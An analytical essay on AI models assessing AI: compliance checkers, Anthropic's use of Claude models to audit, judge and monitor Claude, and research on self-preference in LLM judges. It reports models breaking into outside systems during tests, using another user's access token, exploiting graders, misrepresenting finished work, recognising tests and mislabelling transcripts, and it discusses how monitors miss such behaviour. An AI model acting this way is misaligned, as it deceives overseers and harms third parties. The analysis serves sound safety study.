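Results can also depend on which model a tool uses. Tao and colleagues gave a chatbot the same case twice with the same prompt. It wrongly called the system prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o, and correctly called it high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. In another conversation, the chatbot changed its answer from prohibited to high-risk after the user objected. The user was right, but a company whose system is prohibited could object too. GPT-5.5 and most of the other systems in Virgolin and colleagues' test held up well when a simulated user suggested that their answers might be wrong, so newer models may be less likely to give in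 to mistaken objections.

### What 90% accuracy means

Suppose a regulator receives 1,000 files, of which 100 describe systems that break the rule. Its checker correctly classifies 90% of those 100 files and 90% of the other 900.

| | Checker flags | Checker passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the rule | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Follows the rule | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 180 | 820 | 1,000 |

Half of the 180 flags are wrong, because there are nine times as many compliant files as violations, which leaves more room for false flags. An official who fined every flagged company would fine 90 innocent ones. If people review the flagged files first, they can clear those companies, and they read 180 files instead of 1,000. At €7,500 a file, the cost of review falls from €7.5 million to €1.35 million. However, nobody reviews the ten violations that were not flagged.

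Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether that is a good trade-off. A checker that passes everything is also right on 90% of these files. A more lenient checker might be right on 99% of the good files but only 60% of the bad ones. It would be right on 951 of the 1,000 files and flag only 69, but it would pass 40 violations instead of ten. A company choosing a tool for self-assessment might prefer this one because it flags fewer files and has a higher overall score. A regulator should ask for separate error rates on good and bad files.

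The regulator can look for the missing ten by having people recheck some of the passed files. If they recheck 100 chosen at random, they have nearly a three-in-four chance of finding at least one violation. This would take little work and could show that the checker misses violations, but it wouldn't identify the other files it got wrong.

A second model could read all 820 passed files. If it were also right 90% of the time and its mistakes were independent of the first model's, it would catch nine of the ten violations and raise 81 more false alarms. AIReg-Bench gives a reason to doubt that the two models' mistakes would be completely independent. GPT-4o and Grok 3 mini come from different companies, yet their scores agreed at a kappa of 0.92, while neither model's agreement with the experts exceeded 0.78. Both were too lenient, apparently on many of the same excerpts.

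### Writing for the checker

These calculations assume that companies don't tailor their files to the checker. Marino and colleagues warn that developers could shape their documentation to get a good result. Tao and colleagues add that users could leave out facts, choose vague descriptions or keep questioning a chatbot until they like the answer.

Much of this is innocent, and some of it is useful. A company that runs the checker before filing may discover that it forgot to describe its logs, or that it never kept any, and fix the problem. But changing a sentence is easier than changing a product. If the checker objects to "recruiters rarely review rejected applicants", the company can hire more recruiters, or it can write "recruiters retain full authority to review all applicants", which may be true even if recruiters still rarely review the rejected ones.

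Suppose that 50 of the 100 violators in the 1,000-file example reword their files well enough to pass. The checker still catches 90% of the other 50, so 55 violations now get through instead of 10. Flags drop from 180 to 135, and a regulator who watched only the flags would conclude that compliance had improved.

Keeping the checker secret might slow this down, but then honest companies couldn't use it to find their own mistakes. O'Keefe and Frazier suggest that companies that properly use an approved tool could get favourable treatment, such as fewer inspections or a presumption that they complied. They would deny this treatment to any company that misled the tool or gave it incomplete information. That seems right, but the regulator would still have to detect the deception, and fewer inspections would make that harder.

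The company that supplies the checker may have a financial interest in its results. Six of the 12 checkers that Tao and colleagues studied came from industry, and several providers also advertise legal advice or compliance software. A provider that sells help with high-risk systems has a reason to tell visitors that their systems are high-risk, and one that depends on repeat customers has a reason to be lenient. Tao and colleagues did not test for either bias.

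### When a model writes the file too

A company can also have a model write the documentation. Engineers dislike the job, and a model can turn their notes into clear prose that covers every heading. If another model then approves the documentation, the whole process may take only an afternoon, and it may be unclear what anyone has checked.

AIReg-Bench shows that convincing documentation is weak evidence of compliance, although that was not its purpose. It used gpt-4.1-mini to write excerpts of documentation for systems that did not exist, and told the model to make up evidence and findings where it needed them. The legal experts also scored how plausible each excerpt was as real documentation, and 77% of their scores were 4 or 5 out of 5. A cheap model from 2025 could therefore write convincing test results for imaginary software. A better reader would not solve this, because an invented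 test result can be consistent with the rest of the file.

The second model can still detect some problems, such as a file that never mentions human oversight or gives two different sizes for the same dataset. But it can't tell whether a recruiter has ever overridden a ranking. An engineer writing the oversight section may look for the override and find that it doesn't work. A model writing the section from the design plan may describe the override the way the plan does, and the second model will compare that description with the Act and pass it.

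At least some of the evidence of compliance has to come from the system itself, not from the company's description of it. An assessor could pick a date and ask for that day's log, or submit a test application and try to reverse its ranking. This takes longer than reading documents, which is perhaps why the free tools don't do it. Nearly all of the checkers in Tao and colleagues' study can help classify a system by risk, but only four or five cover each of the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, such as record-keeping and data governance.

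A dispute over security certificates illustrates how a review could become a formality. Business customers often ask suppliers for SOC 2 or ISO 27001 reports, in which an outside auditor vouches for a company's security. In March 2026, the anonymous author deepdelver (2026), in *Delve*, accused the startup Delve, which automates this work, of faking evidence and generating the auditors' conclusions for them. Audit firms then allegedly approved the reports without proper scrutiny.

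Delve denied the accusations, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The company said that it doesn't issue compliance reports, that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions, and that the allegedly pre-filled evidence was standard templates.

If the accusations against Delve are true, hundreds of companies may be relying on reports that don't reflect their security. The accusations concern fraud more than a model's bad judgement. A dishonest firm could do the same without AI, though automation would let it do so for many more customers at once. Delve's defence describes an ordinary division of labour, in which the software company supplies the templates and the auditor signs the opinion. A customer can't tell from the finished report whether either of them looked at the system.

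## How developers use their own models to assess their models' safety

A developer has access to the system itself, so it can observe the system's behavior as well as check its documentation. Observing a model across hundreds of thousands of tasks produces far more text than staff can read, so developers use other models they have trained, and sometimes the model they are testing, to review much of it.

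Anthropic's assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 is a good one to follow from start to finish, because Anthropic named the model it used for most of the jobs:

| Job | Assessing model | How a mistake could reach the conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Debugging test software, analysing results | Claude Opus 4.6 | A bad repair makes a test easier to pass |
| Playing users and inventing tools | Claude Opus 4.5, helpful-only | It never creates the situation in which the model misbehaves |
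| Scoring those conversations | Claude Opus 4.5, helpful-only | It scores harmful behaviour as harmless |
| Grading programming work | Claude Opus 4.5 | It accepts a false claim that the work is finished |
| Summarising and rating training transcripts | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | The summary leaves out the worrying step |
| Monitoring use by staff | Claude Opus 4.5, then Sonnet 4.5 | It doesn't flag a harmful action, so nobody reads about it |
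| Finding faults in customers' conversations | Claude Haiku 4.5, then Opus 4.5 | Haiku passes a fault, so Opus never sees it |
| Giving an overall opinion | Claude Opus 4.5 | It repeats a mistake from the reports it read |

Opus 4.5 preceded Opus 4.6, and Sonnet and Haiku are smaller Claude models. A helpful-only version lacks the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. All the assessing models except Opus 4.6 itself were siblings, at step 3 on the scale of closeness.

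### Repairing the test code

A safety test is usually a large program that sets up a simulated computer, gives the model a task, records what it does and scores the result. When the program crashes, an engineer has to find out whether the model or the test failed. Anthropic's staff, who were short of time, used Opus 4.6 extensively for this debugging through Claude Code, the company's programming tool.

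Suppose a test of whether a model sabotages code keeps timing out, and the model fixes the test by counting every unfinished run as "no sabotage". The error message disappears and the measured sabotage rate falls. The model could do this without a bad motive, since hurried programmers often get rid of errors this way. An engineer who reads the change would object, but Anthropic warned that teams may accept changes they don't fully understand.

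Some mistakes in test software survive until publication. In the month after releasing Opus 4.6, Anthropic corrected some of the model's capability scores because a better cheating detector had found answers that the model reached by unintended means. The corrections were small; the score on one web-research test, for example, fell from 83.97% to 83.73%.

Anthropic named the risk of tampering by a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developer did not intend. It considered this risk insignificant because it believed that models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent aims of this kind, and because it had found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6.

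The lack of evidence is partly a circular reason. Some of the evidence came from tests that Opus 4.6 had helped to repair and analyse, and a model that had tampered successfully would also have left nothing to find. How much this matters depends on how far the tampering could have gone. Call the chance of dangerous aims before testing *p*, and the chance that the tests would expose them *d*. If a harmless model always passes, then:

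chance of dangerous aims after a clean result = p(1 − d) ÷ (1 − pd)

Suppose *p*, the chance that the model is dangerous before testing, is 1%. If the tests catch nine dangerous models in ten, a clean result lowers that chance to about 0.1%. If the model's access to the tests reduces the catch rate to five in ten, a clean result lowers the chance to only about 0.5%. If the model could always evade the tests, Anthropic would learn nothing from a clean result, and the chance would stay at 1%.

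Because Anthropic used Claude to help audit Claude, its conclusion depends more on the belief that current training methods seldom produce dangerous aims. The conclusion may still be right, but that belief is based on experience with earlier Claude models, which Anthropic had also audited partly with Claude.

The best defence of the assessment is that much of the evidence was gathered and judged without Opus 4.6's help. An older model ran and scored the audits. Staff who had used Opus 4.6 for ordinary work sent in hundreds of observations, outside organisations ran their own tests, and researchers examined Opus 4.6's internal activity as well as its words. To hide a dangerous aim, Opus 4.6 would have had to mislead all of these assessors without leaving a suspicious edit in code that staff could reread.

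This is convincing for a model that is bad at hiding things. Opus 4.6 was significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks unnoticed when researchers told it to. Anthropic found this concerning, but not enough to undermine its other conclusions. In a separate exercise, Anthropic's auditing system and a human reviewer identified models that researchers had trained to sabotage the company. Those models sabotaged overtly, so the exercise is only weak evidence about whether the same methods would catch a careful saboteur.

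### Playing the user

Most of the numbers on Opus 4.6's behaviour come from what Anthropic calls an automated behavioural audit. People wrote about 770 short descriptions of situations where a model might behave badly, and an auditor model turned each one into a conversation with Opus 4.6. The auditor played the user, invented tools and their results, and went back to try another approach if the first didn't work. It did this three times for each description, producing about 2,400 investigations and around 100,000 queries. Anthropic used a helpful-only auditor, presumably because an ordinary model might refuse to play a user with harmful plans.

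The judge can't score a failure that the auditor never provokes. If a model did something dangerous once in a million queries, the behavior would have only about a 10% chance of appearing in an audit of 100,000 queries, but it would occur about ten times a day in a product that answered ten million queries daily. Anthropic accepts that an audit of this size is certain to miss some very rare failures.

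An auditor can also miss common failures if it works in the wrong setting. In a small pilot, Anthropic let the auditor test Opus 4.6 in a simulated desktop with ordinary office programs, and the auditor got the model to write detailed instructions for producing mustard gas. Some kinds of misuse that turned up there were absent or much rarer in the main audit, which used only text. The pilot suggests that the main audit made Opus 4.6 look safer than it was. It also shows that an auditor can find serious faults in a model from its own family.

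The model may also detect that the user is simulated. Opus 4.6 could often distinguish tests from real use, even when its output didn't mention the difference. To make the scenarios more realistic, Anthropic gave the auditor records of real high-stakes work inside the company to imitate, and a filter removed simulated users and tools that behaved implausibly. Researchers also suppressed the model's internal signs of recognising a test, then ran audits again. Anthropic concluded that this recognition had modestly reduced bad behaviour in the tests, mostly by making the model less likely to cooperate with misuse.

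People chose the situations in the main audit, but models chose them in a follow-up. In each of about fifty rounds, twenty auditors worked in parallel, then a model read their combined findings and proposed twenty new directions. The follow-up clarified several narrow faults and found nothing broadly at odds with the other results. This approach can pursue a lead much further than a fixed list of situations allows, but a thousand investigations planned by Claude may all miss a behaviour that no Claude model considers worrying.

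### Grading the conversations

A judge, also a helpful-only Opus 4.5, scored every conversation for more than twenty characteristics, such as deceiving or flattering users. (One caption in the system card names Claude Opus 4 as the judge, apparently by mistake.) Anthropic then averaged the scores and compared them with those of other models.

Comparing models' scores removes some kinds of bias. Anthropic used the same auditor, judge and instructions for every model, so a judge that was equally lenient to all of them would not change their order. If the judge favoured its own output, it would have raised the score of Opus 4.5, Anthropic's main comparison for Opus 4.6. Self-preference therefore can't easily explain why the new model did about as well as the old one. A bigger concern is a fault that both models share and neither would flag as a fault, because it would be missing from both scores.

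Average scores also hide severe behaviour when it is rare. If a judge scores conversations from 1 to 10, a single 10 among 2,400 conversations raises the average by less than 0.004. In an example from Anthropic, a model that helps to develop chemical weapons a quarter of the time and one that always helps to spoil a friend's birthday party could get similar scores for cooperating with misuse. The company also published charts that help by separating rare, severe behaviour from frequent, mild behaviour. But in the exercise with the deliberately trained saboteurs, the scores alone were not enough to distinguish some of the dangerous models from models that were merely unreliable, and a person had to read the conversations.

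A judge could also give a false label on purpose. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe high-stakes simulations in which leading models mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. These show that models can do this, but not that a judge has done it in a real safety assessment.

Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.8, a later model, covered about 2,600 sessions. Claude Mythos Preview and a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7 did the investigating and scoring, and Opus 4.7 also summarised the transcripts from training. Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for models before Mythos Preview.

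The audit and the training review agree, but they may not be independent evidence, because the related models used in them may share assumptions. If Anthropic's training had taught all of these models to accept confident progress reports as accurate, none of them would give Opus 4.8 a lower score for writing one.

In about 0.1% of training episodes, Opus 4.8 wrote about satisfying its grader in ways that departed from the purpose of the task. When researchers decoded the model's internal activity in a sample of episodes, they found signs of exploiting the grader in about 0.5%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the higher one depends on how researchers worded the question and includes cases that Anthropic considers harmless. Still, a second judge reading the same text would have missed any signs that appeared only in the model's internal activity.

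The UK's AI Security Institute and Andon Labs, a testing company, repeated the audit on a smaller scale with Petri, an open-source toolkit that Anthropic adapted from its own system. This allowed people outside Anthropic to choose scenarios and read the results. The method was still largely Anthropic's, so a weakness in it could have affected both sets of results.

### Reading transcripts from training and use

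Transcripts from training and a model's first weeks of work also record how it behaves outside scenarios written to test it. To look for warning signs in training, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts and had Sonnet 4.5 summarise them, then rate each summary for surprising or worrying behaviour.

The second reading found many problems, including invented stock prices and claims to have used tools that the model had never called. But it covered only the summary, so it could not recover anything that the first reading had left out. An agency that reads only a summary of its public comments takes the same risk. The risk may be slightly greater here, because the same model decided both which details were too minor to include and what counted as worrying.

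While Anthropic's staff used early versions of Opus 4.6 for ordinary programming, a monitor based on Opus 4.5 checked about 10% of the model's actions. Sonnet 4.5 helped to analyse the actions the monitor flagged. A harmful action that happened only once had about a one in ten chance of being checked, however good the monitor was.

Staff reports were a useful check on the monitor. One employee asked Opus 4.6 to submit a code change, but the model wasn't logged in to the service it needed. It searched an internal system, found another user's access token and used it, although it knew whose token it was. The monitor found similar incidents and nothing worse. This agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two Claude models, because the employees who complained were not looking at the monitor's flags.

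Anthropic tried two methods of assessing conversations with customers, and they produced opposite results on which of two models more often misrepresented how much of a job it had finished. In the first, Haiku 4.5 looked for faults in conversations that users had rated or harm filters had flagged, and Opus 4.5 confirmed what Haiku found. By this count, Opus 4.6 misrepresented its work more often than Opus 4.5 did. In the second, researchers took conversations in which smaller Claude models had misbehaved and had both Opus models answer afresh. In this test, Opus 4.6 misrepresented its work less often than Opus 4.5.

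The judges could be right in both cases, because the methods use different conversations. But Anthropic also said it had not validated the judges' decisions on some of the categories as fully as it wanted. A reader who saw only one of the counts would have had a clear answer and no reason to doubt it.

### The incident that the search missed

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into other organisations' real computer systems during security tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. The company found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

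Anthropic said in September that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on an agentic search, in which an AI system decides where to look. The search missed a set of transcripts. Staff noticed this in August while collecting material for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth incident in the missed transcripts.

The fourth incident took place in January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A month later, Anthropic reported in the model's system card that it had found no evidence of dangerous coherent aims. The incident doesn't contradict that statement, because Anthropic has found no sign that the model was pursuing anything except its assigned task. But the statement is a good deal less reassuring given that the model had broken into strangers' computers during Anthropic's own pre-release tests, and Anthropic did not identify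 the incident until about seven months later.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%, and Claude reviewed all of them. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious.

Finding all four incidents again is encouraging but isn't a strong test. A search with a 70% chance of finding each incident would still find all four about a quarter of the time. Anthropic also knew about those four before it designed the search, so they may have been easier to find than unfamiliar kinds of incidents.

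Anthropic's first explanation of the incidents was wrong. In July it said they were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had repeatedly written in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. By September, researchers had rerun parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. Stronger evidence that its surroundings were real did not meaningfully change what Claude Mythos 5 did until that evidence became unambiguous. Anthropic now thinks the model interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue, and that it was a mistake to infer what Claude believed from what it wrote.

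A model judge can make the same mistake as Anthropic's staff. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the event, and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's account of where it was, but would have caught the other incidents. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught this kind of behaviour reliably.

Fresh copies of Mythos 5, however, were much more likely than the copy doing the task to recognise that the system was real when researchers showed them individual results from the incident without the history. So a model can usefully review its own conduct, at least if it sees the evidence before the original copy's justification for its actions.

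Anthropic's pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. The company had never run a security exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and could not be solved within the permitted limits. When it built one, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in roughly 30%. Neither the people who wrote the audit scenarios nor the models that acted them out had come up with this kind of exercise.

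### Why people can't read it all

Anthropic had no realistic way to do this search without a model. At five minutes per transcript, a person would need about 770,000 hours, or more than 400 years of full-time work, to judge the 9.2 million transcripts that Claude reviewed. The whole pool would take more than 20,000 years. Five minutes is a low estimate, because the runs in the four incidents each contained 10 to 34 hours of activity.

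Reading a random sample would work even less well here than it does for public comments. The four incidents account for seven runs, because one of them happened four times. A random sample of 10,000 transcripts from the pool would have about a 1 in 7,000 chance of including any of those runs. A model that misses a third of the incidents is therefore far more useful than a person who reads the sample perfectly, since that person would almost certainly see none of them.

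This is a strong argument for using models to search transcripts, but a weaker one for relying on their results to conclude that nothing is left to find. A person can read a flagged transcript and check whether the flag was correct, but if a model passes 480 million transcripts, people can check only a tiny fraction of them.

Anthropic runs filters that should stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters did not run on its human feedback platforms, where about 50,000 contractors had around 133 million exchanges with its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had written.

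Sonnet 5 flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from exercises in which contractors tried to provoke bad behaviour. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 chosen at random from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a few conversations contained information that could be used for both harmful and legitimate purposes.

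Those 92 transcripts show that Sonnet 5 raised many false alarms, as a cautious search should. They can't show how many dangerous conversations it missed. Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap increased the risk to the public, partly because most of the conversations were short. It also thinks finding this gap makes it more likely that there are others it doesn't know about.

Anthropic said it disclosed the failures partly so that other developers would look for the same gaps. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards. Outsiders know more about Anthropic's failures because it has disclosed more, so known failures are a poor basis for deciding whose assessments to trust.

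### Claude reviews the risk report

All this work by models eventually supports a written argument about risk. One of the main claims in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice. That claim rests partly on the alignment assessment, so a mistake by an auditor or judge in a single conversation can affect the company's overall rating.

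In August Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low", up from "very low" in February. It thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but it raised the rating because the incidents had made it less certain. Anthropic gave the same explanation in September in the system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

In his commentary *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi (2026), a writer who follows the AI companies closely, agrees with the higher rating but finds several of the arguments weak. Anthropic relies partly on monitoring to catch misbehaviour by its models, but Zvi points out that the company didn't notice its own test models on the open internet until it went back to look. He also doubts that the company's tests can rule out hidden abilities, since a model with such abilities might recognise the tests.

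Before publishing, Anthropic asked a Claude model to review the section on misalignment. It had already tried something similar with Opus 4.6, when it gave Opus 4.5 access to internal reports and discussions and asked for an overall assessment of the new model. Opus 4.5 reported progress, but also overeagerness and weaker safeguards when Opus 4.6 operated a computer. Anthropic called this evidence "somewhat decoupled from our own judgment". The evidence can't have been very decoupled, because Opus 4.5's information about Opus 4.6 came mainly from what Anthropic's staff had written. The company found the assessment largely fair, but said Claude lacked the research skills to be an independent authority.

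The reviewer in August was Claude Mythos 5, one of the models whose risk the report assesses. According to The Next Web, Anthropic gave it access to internal Slack channels, documents and the company's code, and asked whether the draft misrepresented, left out or unnecessarily redacted anything the company knew. The review took 24 minutes. Mythos 5 began by noting that it was a Claude model reviewing an assessment of Claude models, and it called the section candid and largely faithful.

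It also criticized one part of the argument as "more reassuring than the full record supports". The argument relied on a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training, but that mechanism had failed repeatedly, and some of the tests had leaked into the training data. A model that has seen a test in training may pass it without being any safer. Zvi similarly worries that a company that knows what it will measure is likely to train towards the measurement.

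The other complaint was that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident that Mythos 5 considered among the most informative about the models' alignment. Mythos 5 argued that the company could have published a less specific version. It also revealed that senior people at Anthropic had disagreed about whether to raise the risk rating.

Anthropic printed the review in the report and called the criticisms fair. It said that, with more time, all of them except the one about the redaction would have been worth addressing in more detail, but it did not delay the report to do so.

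The complaints deserve more weight than the praise because they can be checked. An employee can look up whether the data mechanism failed, and if the records confirm it, the source of the complaint doesn't matter. "Largely faithful" is a judgement about everything the reviewer read and everything it didn't open in those 24 minutes, so a reader can't check it. A company can also publish a few specific complaints fairly comfortably when the overall verdict is favourable. It would help to know whether Anthropic asked for the review more than once, and whether it decided beforehand to publish the result whatever it was.

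Mythos 5 did have one advantage over the outside reviewers in that it could compare the report with the messages and code behind it. METR's review of the same section, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

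## Why a model can misjudge itself and its relatives

A model that reviews a program it wrote may approve a security hole because it rates text that resembles its own more highly. It may also lack the knowledge to recognise the hole, in which case a related model may lack it too. Or it may judge the code more leniently because it wrote it earlier in the same conversation. A fresh copy of the model without that conversation might correct the last problem, but probably not the other two. A model could also misreport on purpose to protect itself or another model, but ordinary mistakes can produce the same approvals.

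### Bias or merit

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had three models summarise news articles, then choose between their own summaries and ones by another model or a person. All three tended to favour their own. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from the others 73.5% of the time. Training GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own writing better also increased their preference for it, which suggests that the models preferred their own summaries because they recognised them.

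A model may also prefer its own summary because that summary is better. If a model chooses its own work over a weaker model's nine times in ten, and careful readers would do the same, it is judging well. Researchers therefore need a separate measure of quality to detect bias. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) subtracts an outside judgement of an answer from the score the model gave its own answer. If a model gives its essay 8 and the outside judges give it 7, the extra point counts as bias, which assumes that the outside judges scored the essay accurately.

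On tasks with answers that a researcher can check, such as mathematics, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models favoured their own answers mostly because those answers were right. But when strong models were wrong, which is when an assessor most needs a reliable judge, they chose their own answers more often than weaker models did.

Even that may not be favouritism. A model usually gets a question wrong because the question is hard for it, and it may then have to guess when it judges the answers. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated guessing from bias by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question:

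bias = support for its own wrong answer − support for another model's wrong answer

In one test, Qwen2.5-72B compared answers to questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. When its own answer was wrong and the alternative was right, it gave its own answer an average 62% chance of being better. It gave other models' wrong answers about 43%. Only the 19-point difference is evidence of bias, and it comes from just 50 questions.

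Across 37,448 comparisons, this control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured. Roytburg and colleagues also repeated the news-summary experiment, using GPT-5 to decide which summaries were worse. On one set of articles, GPT-4's support averaged 49% for its own inferior summaries and about 67% for other models' inferior summaries, so if anything it favored the other models. Some bias remained after the control, especially in the larger Qwen models, so the effect is probably real but much smaller than the early studies suggested.

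*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested ten newer models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model picked 20 story elements, such as events and characters, from a fixed list of 200, so that writing style would not differ. Each model then scored all the selections from 1 to 7 without being told their source.

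Kimi K2.6 gave its own selections 1.09 points more than it gave the others, but this may reflect their quality rather than bias, since nearly every other judge also ranked them among the best. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge, judges favored their own selections by an average of 0.003 points. That calculation excluded two judges because they gave almost everything similar scores. Including them raised the average to 0.18, but self-preference was not significant in a further analysis of all ten judges that let the effect differ between them.

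This is good evidence that current models don't favour their own choices when they can't see who made them. It is weaker evidence about whether they favour their own documents, because a list of story elements has no style, and style may be how a model recognises its own writing.

### Passing its own failures

A compliance check usually consists of yes-or-no questions. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether clear questions of this kind prevent self-preference. They mostly used requirements that a program can verify. Some were simple instructions, such as writing an answer without commas, and others were tests that code had to pass.

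For each of 12 models, they looked only at requirements that an answer had failed. They then compared how often the model wrongly passed its own failures with how often it wrongly passed those of unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference:

| Judge | Following instructions | Passing code tests | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 0.93 |
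| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.15 | 1.71 | 0.90 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.71 |

GPT-5 was the most accurate judge of the code tests, with 97% of its verdicts correct, but it was also by far the most lenient towards its own failures. If it wrongly passed 2% of other models' failed tests, a ratio of 20 would mean that it wrongly passed about 40% of its own. An assessor who looked only at overall accuracy would choose GPT-5 and could miss its leniency towards itself.

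The instruction results are much less alarming. Most of the ratios were slightly above 1, but only two of the 12 judges had ratios that differed significantly from 1. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 was not statistically significant because GPT-5 made too few mistakes for a precise estimate.

Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they account for task difficulty. Even so, part of GPT-5's ratio may come from blind spots. A model that is good at programming fixes the bugs it can detect, so the bugs that remain in its code are the ones it is worst at detecting. A regulator would care more about the bad code that got through than about the cause, but the cause affects what might help. Removing the author's name could reduce favouritism, but it can't improve a judge's ability to detect bugs.

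The medical results come from HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants with less objective requirements. No program can mark such answers, so the majority vote of a panel of judges, also models, served as the correct verdict. Self-preference shifted some models' scores by up to 10 points. GPT-5 overestimated its own performance by about 4 points relative to the panel, while Llama 4 Maverick was harsher on itself than on others. The bias was stronger for questions about communication or when to send someone to emergency care than for questions about accuracy.

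### Favouring relatives

A developer can avoid strict self-review by having an older or smaller model do the judging. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested whether this is enough with four families of models that anyone can download. Judges from each family compared pairs of answers to 194 prompts, and no judge saw its own text. Every comparison shared one point between the two answers, so an average family would get 50% of the points:

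| Family of the answer | Share from its own family's judge | Average share from the other judges | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |

(The Llama difference reflects rounding.)

Comparing the scores that different judges give the same family's answers separates a judge's bias toward its own family from the quality of the answers. By this measure, the Qwen and Yi judges have the same bias, and the average across the four families is 6.7 points. Comparing a judge's scores for its own family with its scores for the others mixes bias with quality. By that method, the Yi judge looks unbiased because it gave Yi's answers about half the points, even though the other three judges scored those answers considerably lower. The Qwen judge looks very biased,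 with a gap of 16 points, largely because Qwen wrote the best answers.

Two people also compared some of the answers without knowing which model had written them. Adding their verdicts to the analysis did not reduce the family effect. But the two people agreed on only 266 of 400 comparisons, so small differences in quality could still contribute to the effect.

Familiarity may explain much of the effect. A language model predicts the next piece of text, and their relatives' answers were easier for the judges to predict. Accounting for this reduced the family effect by 61%. If this explanation is right, a judge can favour a relative without recognising it.

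For a clear violation, 6.7 points may not matter, but they could decide a close call or the order of two models with similar scores. The order of the answers mattered far more in this experiment, since swapping them changed the winner in 55.4% of comparisons. Awuni and colleagues ran every comparison in both orders to cancel out this effect, but an assessor in a hurry might not.

Models can also be related through their training data, even if different companies made them. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each write answers to 30,000 prompts. They then trained a separate copy of a small model from a fourth company, Mistral, on each set of answers. The three original models judged the trained copies against one another.

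Li and colleagues measured how much better a student did with its own teacher as judge than with the rival teacher. A score of 20% would mean, for example, that each teacher gave its own student 60% of the wins while the rival gave that student 40%. For students of GPT-4o and Gemini, the score depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that had written the training data:

| Relation of the judge to the source of the training data | Score |
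|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| The source had itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same family, same series | 8.9% |
| Same family, different series | 2.8% |

The bias score was about zero for students of GPT-4o and Llama. Among types of question, it was lowest on those with definite answers, such as mathematics. It fell to 5.2% when the teachers only chose between answers for the student to learn from instead of writing them.

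The teachers recognised their students' work no better than chance, but a simple text classifier correctly identified a student's teacher 82% of the time. The students had apparently picked up habits of style and format that their teachers liked but did not recognise. Asking a judge whether it recognises the author would therefore reveal little. Company names are not a reliable guide either, because a competitor's model could have learned from the assessed model's output, and most developers don't disclose all their training data.

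### Making the same mistakes

A model that judges without favoritism can still miss a related model's mistake, because it would have made the same one. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers.

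Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. The marking model generally gave less accurate models too much credit, because it counted their wrong answers as right whenever it had made the same mistake. This inflation was often larger for models from the same company as the marking model. More accurate models got too little credit, because the marking model counted their correct answers as wrong when its own answers were wrong. If a developer uses an older model to judge a newer one, the older model might accept errors that both make and mark some of the newer model's improvements as errors.

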